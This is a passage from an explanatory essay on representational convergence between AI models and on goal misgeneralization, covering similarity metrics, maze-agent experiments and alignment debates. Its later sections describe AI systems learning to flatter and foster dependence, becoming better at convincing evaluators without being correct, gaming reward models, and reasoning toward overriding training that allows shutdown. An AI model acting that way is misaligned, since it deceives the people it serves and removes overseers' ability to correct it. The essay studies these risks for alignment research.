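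The reply also makes the hypothesis harder to test, since a defender can blame any missing concept on a learner's lack of ability. The hypothesis would still be refuted if generally capable learners shared an environment but failed to converge because their goals or constraints differed. The translation theorem can't settle the matter, because it covers only observations that both learners predict. The two cameras, for example, might share predictions about brightness but not about colour.

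### An AI with more data or ability than people

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that a far more capable AI would still have our natural concepts, along with others that we lack. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to progress in science. An old theory's natural latents should carry over to a better theory wherever the old one already makes correct predictions, much as Newtonian gravity remains an approximation to general relativity. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* notes that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and that we may similarly lack concepts that a superintelligent AI would have.

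In the same discussion, a defender of the hypothesis conjectures that natural abstractions form a discrete set, with none arbitrarily close to another. On this view, a tribe on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but any two people who have the concept will mean the same thing by it. If the conjecture is true, a rough match between a human concept and an AI's is enough to identify the concept. Otherwise, two concepts could match in every test so far and differ in the next case.

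The theorem becomes less useful as an AI gets better at prediction, because it requires the AI's predictions to agree with the person's. Someone who knows only a coin's bias gives every flip the same probability of heads. An AI that measured the force and spin of each toss could predict the results much better, so the two would no longer agree about individual flips. They might still agree about other observations, and the theorem would apply only to those.

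The convergent abstraction hypothesis predicts that an AI will share more of our concepts the more its training has in common with human experience. Any learner in our universe might need arithmetic, objects and causes, but an AI that learned from human writing is much more likely to have concepts of money and promises than one that learned mainly from scientific instruments or its own experiments. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly points out that a single dictionary entry is enough to translate a word between two cultures that both know the thing it names. Explaining "horse" to people who have never seen one takes a description of its anatomy and behaviour, and of how it differs from other animals. The hypothesis also predicts that concepts which match in ordinary use can stop matching when a powerful system searches for extreme cases, as "apple" did for the image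 classifier.

The natural abstraction hypothesis may not be true of all concepts, even if it is true of many. Another commenter argues that the concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, while the concept of justice also depends on human social instincts, which depend on the particular way humans evolved. But once enough people act on a concept, understanding it helps to predict what happens around them. An AI that predicts human behaviour well would therefore need some concept of what people call just, although it could have that concept without acting on it.

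## How similar are the concepts of different models?

Researchers can check whether two trained networks have formed the same concepts by giving them the same inputs and comparing their representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) started the current debate about such comparisons. It proposed that networks trained on different data for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. According to the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are both shadows of one world, and networks that learn from either come to represent that world.

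### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models with different architectures, training data and objectives. The models that did well on a wide range of tasks had similar representations, while the weaker models differed more from one another.

They then compared image models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representations of the captions resembled the image models' representations of the pictures. In a separate test, more detailed captions also increased the similarity.

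They suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealized learner that predicts which observations occur close together. Its best representation $f$ satisfies

$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}+c,$$

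where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur together and $c$ is a constant. The right-hand side is close to the table of word frequencies that puts the months in a circle. If every picture and every sentence corresponds to exactly one event in the world, these probabilities are the same for both, so a learner of pictures and a learner of sentences end up with the same products.

Real pictures and sentences don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues mention that no picture clearly conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". The argument works better for colours. Arranging colours by how often they appear together in photographs gives roughly the same layout that language models learn from text, and both layouts resemble human perception.

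### Neighbours and distances

Huh and colleagues mainly measured how much two models agree on which items are neighbours. For each item, they listed the $k$ nearest items in each model and calculated the fraction that appeared on both lists. They then averaged these fractions to get the score.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also takes account of how far apart the items are. Let $K^A_{ij}$ be the product of model A's representations of items $i$ and $j$, after subtracting the average representation from each. Then

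$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}K^A_{ij}K^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}(K^A_{ij})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}(K^B_{ij})^2}} .$$

If each representation is a single number, CKA is the squared correlation between the two models' numbers. Suppose two models place six items on a line:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck | Apple | Pear |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

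Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the neighbour score for $k=1$ is a perfect 1. But CKA is only 0.25, because model A puts the vehicles between the animals and the fruit, while model B puts the fruit in the middle.

CKA can also be high when the neighbour score is low. Suppose one model puts a cat, a dog and a horse at 0, 1 and 3, and a car, a van and a truck at 100, 101 and 103. A second model swaps the dog with the horse and the van with the truck. Every item's nearest neighbour changes, so the neighbour score is 0, but CKA is 0.999 because the animals are still far from the vehicles.

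For pictures and captions, the neighbour score reached only 0.16, meaning that an average of 1.6 of each item's ten neighbours matched. Chance would give about 0.01 for the 1,024 pairs in the test, so the agreement is real, but most neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference between the models.

### Correcting for chance

Larger models can seem more alike even if they have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons. First, the CKA of two unrelated representations grows with their width (how many numbers each contains) relative to the number of test items, although the chance level of the neighbour score doesn't depend on width. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so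 deeper models have more chances of a high score. Two 30-layer models allow 900 comparisons, while two 60-layer models allow 3,600.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. If $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

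$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and they saw no systematic increase in CKA with model size. For the neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Distances didn't match across models, even among close neighbours. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

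Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer an explanation in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They treat a representation as a sum of a few attributes, such as "animal" and "furry", plus noise. Cats and dogs share many attributes, so every good model puts them close together. But models can weight the attributes differently, which changes the overall distances.

### How fine is the agreement?

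A test set of 1,024 pictures contains few close matches. A dog's nearest neighbours may just be the other dogs in the set, so two models can agree just by recognizing dogs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) tested this with up to a million pictures and captions. As the test set grew, agreement on the single nearest neighbour between image and language models fell by a factor of 50. Agreement between two models of the same kind, such as two image models, fell by at most a factor of 2. The paper concludes that the original evidence mostly reflects broad categories.

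Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute at least part of the fall to the test itself. In a larger test set, each picture's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the test requires finer distinctions. When the researchers increased a test set from 256 to 16,384 pictures, the median neighbour score between image and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. But the chance level fell faster, so the score rose relative to chance, from about 2 times to about 14 times. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of pictures, the score stayed nearly constant.

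These results are compatible because image and language models agree on broad groupings much more than on fine ones. A forecaster can expect an image model to put a new picture of a dog near pictures of other dogs, and a language model to do the same with its caption, but has little reason to expect the two models to agree on which dogs are most alike.

### Related items and exact distances

The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so comparing the two scores changes two things at once. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separated these differences.

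Their global measure that ignores exact distances uses a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. The score is the fraction of links that two models' trees share. In the six-item example, each tree has five links and the two trees share three of them (cat–dog, car–truck and apple–pear), so the score is 0.6. You et al. then made versions of the tree score and the neighbour score that also require shared links to match in length.

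After calibration, more capable models generally agreed more on which items are linked, both locally and globally. This trend weakened as distances had to match more exactly. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are related, even over long ranges, but much less on how far apart those items are.

The evidence for long-range agreement is weaker than it looks, because a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. All three shared links in the six-item example join an item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by real image and language models did the same. The remaining shared links were more common than expected by chance, but had no established trend with model size.

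### Did calibration remove a real trend?

*From Plato to Aristotle*, published in October 2026, also questions the result that started this dispute. The chance level of CKA differs between layers because it depends on the number of directions in which a layer's activity varies. When researchers calibrate the best match over all layers, the layer with the highest chance level largely determines the threshold, even if the best match is in another layer.

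Suppose a small model's best CKA is 0.40 and its threshold is 0.10, which gives a calibrated score of 0.33. A larger model's best CKA is higher, at 0.50, but one of its other layers raises the threshold to 0.35, so its calibrated score is lower, at 0.23.

Shi and colleagues tested four families of language models. The table shows the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA with image models.

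| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---:|---:|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where CKA grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues instead calibrated CKA at one fixed layer, in the middle or at the end of the model, the trend had the same direction as before in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

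Their results don't establish global convergence either. They tested only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a statistically significant trend. The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the data. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling all representations to the same length. When Shi and colleagues skipped the clipping, the trend in BLOOMZ's middle layer reversed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the neighbour score. The neighbour trend can therefore depend on clipping, even though it persisted after the calibration by Gröger and colleagues.

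### Untrained models can look alike

If similarity reflects what models have learned about the world, training should increase it. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, and found that trained models were less similar to each other than untrained models, whose parameters were still random. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained ones. The neighbour score, which is much less sensitive to width, was also lower for trained models (0.435 against 0.592).

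An untrained model has learned nothing, so its similarity to other models must come from their architecture and the shared input. For instance, two random networks might represent two problems as similar because the problems share many words. A high similarity score therefore means little without an untrained model for comparison.

Whether training makes models less similar depends on which layers are compared and with which measure. Usama and Chang conclude that it does, but they also report a similarity (CKA) of 0.944 in the middle layers of trained models, above the average for untrained models. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) used a different measure and found almost no similarity between untrained models.

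Agreement also fell in the trained models' later layers. Usama and Chang split each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models apparently processed the question in similar ways but produced their answers differently.

Models could represent a problem similarly and still get it wrong. Their representations were more similar, as measured by CKA, on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830). Mathematics showed the opposite pattern, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike. They didn't calibrate these scores against chance, so the differences are more informative than the absolute values.

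The same paper also tested whether models use the information they share. A classifier trained on one model's activity was right 66% of the time when predicting whether another model would answer correctly, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing this information from a model changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of its answers, depending on the test.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain why similarity between models' internal states isn't enough to show what those states represent. Suppose the same internal state occurs when a network is shown a dog and when it is shown a horse in poor light. The state might represent "dog" and occur for the horse by mistake, or it might represent "dog or badly lit horse". Finding the same state in a second network doesn't show which interpretation is right. Landau and Keren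 argue that one must also know how the rest of the network uses the state.

### Comparisons with the human brain

Brains and neural networks have very different architectures, so similarity between them would be stronger evidence of a common solution. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 594 image models and 36 language models with brain scans of four people looking at thousands of photographs. The image models received the photographs and the language models received captions.

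Models that performed better had a higher CKA with the brain, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for image models. CKA also rose early in training, before most of the improvement in performance. In the image models, it reached about 85% of its maximum after 20% of training. A model's width doesn't change during training, so width can't explain this rise.

The participants only looked at pictures, so the study provides little evidence about reasoning or about concepts that are hard to photograph. Brain scans of this kind also miss rapid changes in activity. When Shen and colleagues grouped the models by their similarity to each brain region, the models separated mainly by architecture. Models that perform better tend to be more similar to the brain, but models still differ systematically in how they resemble it.

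Other studies measure how well a weighted sum of a model's activity predicts the brain's. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) warns that this can mislead. In its simulations, the scores depended more on the type of solution a network had learned than on whether the networks being compared performed the same function.

### Shared world, shared data or shared architecture?

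Two models may form similar representations because they learn from the same world, learn from the same records of it, or have the same architecture. The natural abstraction hypothesis depends on the first cause.

The best evidence that models have similar concepts because they learn about the same world comes from models trained on different kinds of data. For example, the layout of colours learned from photographs can be compared with the layout learned from text. But people choose what to photograph and what to write about, so both kinds of data also reflect human interests. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* acknowledges that fully separating the effects of shared data from those of a shared world is still an open problem for large models.

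*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found signs of the other two causes. Architecture predicted the similarity of language models better than the developer or the source of the data did. Three of the four models grouped words on related topics, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that looked different. This suggests the models had mostly learned which words occur together.

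*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to predict what would happen in simulated environments. The networks used the same design for prediction but got their visual input from different image models. Those with transformer image models grew more alike during training, while the one with a convolutional image model stayed different. Architecture may not be the only reason, because the convolutional version was also worse at the tasks. On one task, it succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 68–90% for the others.

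An experiment that varies all three causes separately could tell them apart. Researchers could simulate two worlds with the same planets but different laws of gravity, and record each world twice, with different orbits and different frequencies of each kind of orbit. They could then train two architectures on each of the four datasets and give every network the same starting positions and speeds. Three comparisons would separate the causes:

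- If a shared world matters, networks with different data and architectures will be more alike when they learned from the same world.
- If shared data matter, two architectures will be more alike when they trained on the same recording than on different recordings of one world.
- If shared architecture matters, networks that learned from different recordings of one world will be more alike when their architecture is the same.

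Comparing untrained copies of the models would show how much of the similarity existed before training. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) describes a related experiment that keeps a simulated world separate from the data about it. Models trained on entirely different tasks in that world still developed similar representations. This is evidence that sharing a world helps make representations similar, at least in a small, controlled setting.

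### Do similar representations predict similar behaviour?

Two networks can have identical representations and still behave differently out of distribution. Suppose both represent a figure by two numbers, one for colour (1 for red, −1 for blue) and one for shape (1 for a square, −1 for a circle). The first network uses the colour number to answer, and the second uses the shape number. They give the same answers for the red squares and blue circles in training, and both similarity scores are perfect on every picture. Yet the networks disagree on every blue square, because they use the same representation differently.

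Models can also give the same answers while having different representations. If a network multiplies its colour number by 100 and a later layer divides it by 100, its answers stay the same, but the distances in its representation change. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proved that models with nearly the same output probabilities can have dissimilar representations. It also found that some image classifiers that performed equally well had substantially different representations.

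*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* provides the closest experimental evidence. After the models had developed similar representations, the researchers added new entities to the simulated world and trained the models further. Some training tasks caused the models to store the new entities separately instead of fitting them into their existing map. Similar representations of the old entities therefore didn't guarantee that the models would handle new ones in the same way.

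Models may also be less similar on unfamiliar inputs. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agree more on common words than on rare ones, and they expect little agreement on inputs far outside the training distribution. If so, a similarity score measured on ordinary pictures or sentences would overstate how alike two models are on unfamiliar inputs, which matter most to a forecaster.

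Researchers could test whether similarity scores help forecast how models generalize by running the ReSi benchmark on inputs from outside the training distribution. ReSi, which *From Layers to Networks* (2026) describes, takes networks that differ only in their random seed and tests whether pairs with more similar representations also make more similar predictions.

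## Does the structure of the world determine which goal an AI learns?

Networks with identical representations can still give different answers, and an AI's concepts could likewise match ours while its goal, the outcome its behaviour tends to bring about across many situations, does not. A hopeful argument tries to get from the structure of the world to the goal in four steps:

1. The structure of the world leads a capable AI to concepts much like ours.
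2. Those concepts include the things people value, such as honesty and freedom from suffering.
3. Training can attach the AI's goal to those concepts.
4. The goal then holds in new situations.

The evidence is much better for the first two premises, which concern what an AI can represent, than for the last two, which concern what it tries to do.

### Understanding what people value

The first premise is roughly the natural abstraction hypothesis, and comparisons between models support it more for broad categories than for fine distinctions. The second is plausible for an AI that learns from human writing. Millidge (2024) argues in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* that people discuss their values so much that a model learns them largely as a by-product of learning to predict text. Millidge adds that language models can already tell ethical situations from unethical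 ones about as well as people can.

Even if an AI's concepts matched ours perfectly, they would not determine its goal. Two chess players can use the same concepts, such as material advantage and king safety, and want opposite results. A swindler needs to understand trust at least as well as an honest salesperson does.

### Why the world corrects beliefs but not goals

The main objection to the third premise is that an AI gets feedback about its beliefs from everything it does, but feedback about its goal only from its trainers. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in 2022, in a passage quoted in Steven Byrnes's *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*: "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." A goal that fits the training cases but differs from the intended goal in other cases gets no such correction from the world.

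*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay written at the interpretability company Goodfire, compares two flaws that training might leave in an AI. In the first, most of the logarithm problems in the training data happen to have answers that start with 2, so the AI learns to favour that digit. Later it gets a logarithm wrong while modelling a suspension bridge, and the bridge model behaves badly in a simulated storm. The AI wants the bridge model to work, so it has a reason to find the error and stop relying on its habit.

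In the second case, the human raters reward flattery along with kindness, and the AI comes to value making people psychologically dependent on it. Nothing fails when the AI acts on this desire. It may notice the desire and dislike it, but it can judge it only by its other current values, and it might decide to drop the kindness instead. People treat their own evolved traits in a similar way. They try to calm the adrenaline rush that hurts them in an exam, but few try to correct their desire for sex just because contraception has separated sex from reproduction.

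An AI that wanted to have whatever values its trainers intended would correct the flaw. But the trainers would first have to instil that desire cleanly enough for it to outweigh the AI's other desires.

The essay also argues that sloppy training still teaches skills. If engineers mean to train a model on weather data and load Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model still learns something useful. Mistakes made when training an AI's values have no such benefit, and they can favour the wrong goal. A sincere AI won't always tell its raters what they want to hear, so it may score lower than an AI that does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

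Beliefs and goals do differ, but less sharply than the chess example suggests. Not every false belief gets corrected. The orbit-predicting network of Vafa and colleagues implied nonsensical forces, and training never corrected them because the predicted positions were accurate. Wrong goals do get corrected while people are watching and can retrain the AI. The important difference is that a false belief eventually interferes with what the AI is trying to do, so the AI has a reason to notice it, whereas a wrong goal interferes only with what people want, so they have to notice it themselves.

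### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an AI competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The classic example comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still played well but ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

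*Institutional AI* (2026) recounts two more of their cases. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. A second agent was trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, it collected all the keys, although it could use only half of them.

Researchers have had trouble defining the phenomenon exactly. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls the definition by Langosco and colleagues semi-formal because it specifies when an agent counts as goal-directed but not how low its reward must be. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic describes the practical problem as ensuring that a model behaves well for the right reasons in situations people can check, so that they can be confident about its behaviour elsewhere.

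### When training can't distinguish two goals

In the original CoinRun levels, getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies (rules for choosing actions) are optimal for both goals on every training distribution. Suppose that on some new distribution, every policy that is optimal for the second goal does very badly on the first. They show that a training method that might produce any agent that performs optimally in training might then produce one that pursues the wrong goal outside training.

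This is because an agent that pursues the second goal everywhere is also optimal in training, so its training performance can't rule out that goal. More examples from the same distributions don't help, as with the red squares and blue circles.

Friedl and colleagues contrast this with an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent that adapts optimally to every change in its environment must have learned the environment's true causal structure. The theorem takes the agent's goal as given and holds for any goal. Enough skill therefore guarantees an accurate picture of the world but does not determine the agent's goal, which is a mathematical version of the objection to the third premise.

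One of their examples concerns honesty. Suppose engineers train an AI to judge whether code is correct, using examples that a human engineer has labelled without mistakes. The goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" then lead to the same answer on every example. They lead to different answers on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to find, which is where people would most want the AI's opinion. If the engineer does make mistakes in training, and they follow a pattern the AI can learn, every agent that performs optimally will repeat the engineer's judgement instead of giving its own.

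The theorem shows only what might happen, because it assumes that training is equally likely to produce any of the optimal agents. Real training has inductive biases, which may favour either the intended goal or the other one.

Trainers can also remove the ambiguity by including levels where the coin is somewhere else. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that a few such levels may not be enough. They imagine a mouse in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1 maze in 10,000, and each maze is scored from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.0001 points per maze on average. If training only gets within 0.001 of the best possible average, it may produce that mouse. The researchers proved that when the share of mazes that distinguish the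 goals is no larger than training's margin of error, a policy that fully pursues the wrong goal can still score within that margin of the best possible average.

Their remedy is to choose the mazes adversarially. A policy's regret in a maze is how far its score falls below the best possible score there. If an adversary always picks the mazes with the highest regret, a mouse that runs to the corner will keep getting mazes with the cheese elsewhere. A policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.001 of the minimum is within 0.001 of optimal on any mixture of the available mazes. In experiments, policies trained with existing methods of this kind misgeneralized less often than those trained the standard way, but still did in some cases.

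The guarantee holds only if trainers can produce cases that distinguish the possible goals and reward the right behaviour in them. This is easy in a maze, where trainers can move the cheese, but if code has bugs that no engineer can find, trainers would not know which answer to reward.

### Which goal do agents learn in practice?

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested which goals agents learn when more than one goal fits their training, and whether a forecaster can predict them. The agents were convolutional networks that received a picture of an 8×8 maze and moved one square at a time. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal object, which ended the episode, and lost 0.1 points for every other step. The 12 possible goal objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring).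 An agent rewarded for reaching red crosses could learn to seek red things, crosses of any colour, or only red crosses.

Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 objects for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one on each of the red and black objects. They left out the blue objects in this second stage because red and blue each fill one channel of the picture, so blue would have duplicated red. This gave them 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

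None of these agents had been in a maze with two objects before. The researchers now tested them on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, which included a new colour and two new shapes. An agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers counted how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

The agents' choices in such mazes were fairly consistent, although training had not required them to be. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, much as chess ratings score players. Excluding near-ties, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. An agent that prefers crosses to rings and rings to diamonds will therefore usually prefer crosses to diamonds. The scores predict an agent's choices from its other choices, which is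 easier than predicting them from its training.

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the most influence and black the least, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. The agent trained on red crosses mainly sought crosses, but the agent trained on red diamonds mainly sought red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither had brought any reward for 3 million steps. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it developed weaker preferences for new features. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained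 only on red crosses did.

All the agents navigated the same kind of maze, with the same walls and rules of movement. Each agent's goal depended on the object it had trained on, the features its network learned most readily, and the order of its training. The structure of the world therefore did not determine the goal, though the goals still followed a pattern.

### Predicting preferences from a training history

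Brown and Young describe this pattern with a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with a list $w$ of ten numbers and simulates how training changes them:

1. Describe each object by a list $\phi$ with one entry for each of the four colours and six shapes. The entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Calculate the object's value to the agent, $v=\phi\cdot Sw$. The matrix $S$ determines how readily agents learn each feature and how much learning about one feature affects another.
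3. Turn values into choices. With objects $A$ and $B$ in the maze, the probability of reaching $A$ is
$$P(A)=\frac{e^{v_A}}{e^{v_A}+e^{v_B}+1},$$
where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
4. Simulate each stage of training by changing $w$ in small steps that increase
$$J=p+\tau\,h(p),\qquad p=\frac{e^{v_g}}{e^{v_g}+1}.$$
Here $v_g$ is the value of the training goal and $p$ is the probability of reaching it. The entropy $h(p)$ is largest when $p$ is one half, so the number $\tau$ controls how far the simulated agent falls short of perfection. The next stage starts from the $w$ that the last one produced.

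The steps in a stage stop changing $w$ when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. For training without other objects in the maze, this gives a formula for the whole stage:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}+\frac{1/\tau-\phi_g\cdot Sw_{\text{old}}}{\|S^\top\phi_g\|^2}\,S^\top\phi_g .$$

This is the smallest change to $w$ that gives the goal the required value.

A simplified case shows why early goals persist. Suppose agents learn all features equally readily, every value starts at 0, and training stops when the goal's value reaches 1. Training on red diamonds divides that value equally between red and diamond. A red cross is then already worth 0.5 because it is red, so a second stage of training on red crosses needs to add only 0.5, which it divides between red and cross.

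| Feature | After red diamonds | After red diamonds, then red crosses | After red crosses only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Red | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Diamond | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cross | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The two-stage agent values diamonds more than crosses, although its latest training rewarded only crosses. The second stage contains no diamonds, so it doesn't lower their value. Reversing the stages would swap the two values. But if the two goals share no feature, the order makes no difference in this simplified case, and Brown and Young found no strong effect of order for such goals.

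The method has 57 adjustable numbers (the entries of $S$, the value of $\tau$ and a starting value for $w$), which are the same for every agent. Brown and Young fitted them to the choices of 298 agents, the original 108 plus 190 trained with distractors (extra objects that don't affect the reward). The fitted $S$ reproduces the difference between the two red goals. If we ignore the small starting value, shape accounts for about 67% of a red cross's value under this $S$, but only 44% of a red diamond's.

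The table shows how well the method predicted the behavior of agents that were not used to fit it. The error measures the difference between the predicted and observed frequencies of reaching one object, the other or neither, with 0 being a perfect match.

| Prediction method | Held-out quarter of training histories | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
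|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| No effect of one feature on another | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probability for each outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The most impressive result is in the middle column, where a method fitted only to agents with a single goal predicted what agents would seek after a second stage of training, with about half the error of guessing. The predictions got much worse when the first stage was left out but hardly changed when the order of the stages was, so the method may not yet describe the effect of order well.

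When Brown and Young fitted the method to all 298 agents, it identified the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. That figure fell to 79.0% when they considered only how often the agent reached one object relative to the other, ignoring how often it reached neither. Both percentages come from the same agents used to fit the method.

A forecaster can't calculate $S$ from the mazes and has to estimate it by watching similar agents make choices outside their training distribution. The method can therefore extend known behaviour to new training histories, but it can't predict how the first agent of a new kind will behave. Brown and Young also tested only one architecture, one training algorithm and at most two stages, with a single random seed for each training history. They assume that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which suits coloured shapes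 but may not hold for a value such as fairness.

### Does a goal survive growing ability?

The fourth premise matters most for an AI that becomes much more capable than it was in training. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicts that such an AI's capabilities will carry over to new situations, but its alignment, meaning its tendency to do what people intend, will not.

Soares expects that some AI will eventually generalize well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training, much as humans reached the moon without evolving to build rockets. In his view, an AI can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully from many different tasks, and those lessons have a simple logical structure. He compares good thinking to a well that pulls in any system that gets close enough. The system can have any goal and still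 be pulled in, and no comparable force pulls it towards the goal people prefer.

Becoming more capable could also undo an AI's earlier training. Suppose engineers train an AI to let people shut it down. An AI that keeps running can achieve more of almost any goal, so an AI that reasons well has an incentive to override that training. Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but it gave them hunger and sexual desire instead of a wish to spread genes. Their descendants became clever enough to understand genetics and to invent condoms, which let them have sex without passing on their genes.

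One commenter on the essay replies that AI will resemble evolution in some ways and differ in others, so we can't conclude much from the analogy until someone works out which differences matter. Another points out that evolution selected behaviour directly, whereas some AI systems learn a model of the world and a reward function separately, then use both to plan. Soares agrees that people have an advantage over natural selection because they can foresee problems and adjust the training, but doubts that current proposals are good enough. Soares also admits that most of the early evidence this view predicts has already appeared, which makes the prediction hard to test before it matters.

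Millidge argues for the reverse, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, and gives five reasons:

- Reward models, which score an AI's outputs during training, are often just a small addition to a large model. This suggests that judging outcomes is easy once a model has good representations.
- An AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume that it is bad and usually do fine. Uncertainty about how to achieve something is harder to handle.
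- Checking is generally easier than producing. For example, verifying a proof takes far less work than finding one.
- People rarely mistake bad situations for good ones. They more often fail because they don't know what they want or can't bring it about.
- Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it.

These reasons mostly concern the ability to judge outcomes. Soares accepts that AI systems will get better at moral questions but says this is little evidence either way about alignment, since a system can know the right answer without being motivated by it. So the two positions are more compatible than their titles suggest. Millidge makes a good case for the first two premises of the hopeful argument, and Soares disputes the last two.

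The remaining disagreement is over whether training can make an AI act on its good judgement. Millidge thinks it is trivial to make an agent plan for a specified value, but doesn't fully understand how to instil values in the parts of an agent that act without planning. Millidge also concedes that an AI that optimizes hard against a reward model may find outputs that the model wrongly scores as excellent. Good judgement on ordinary cases would not prevent this.

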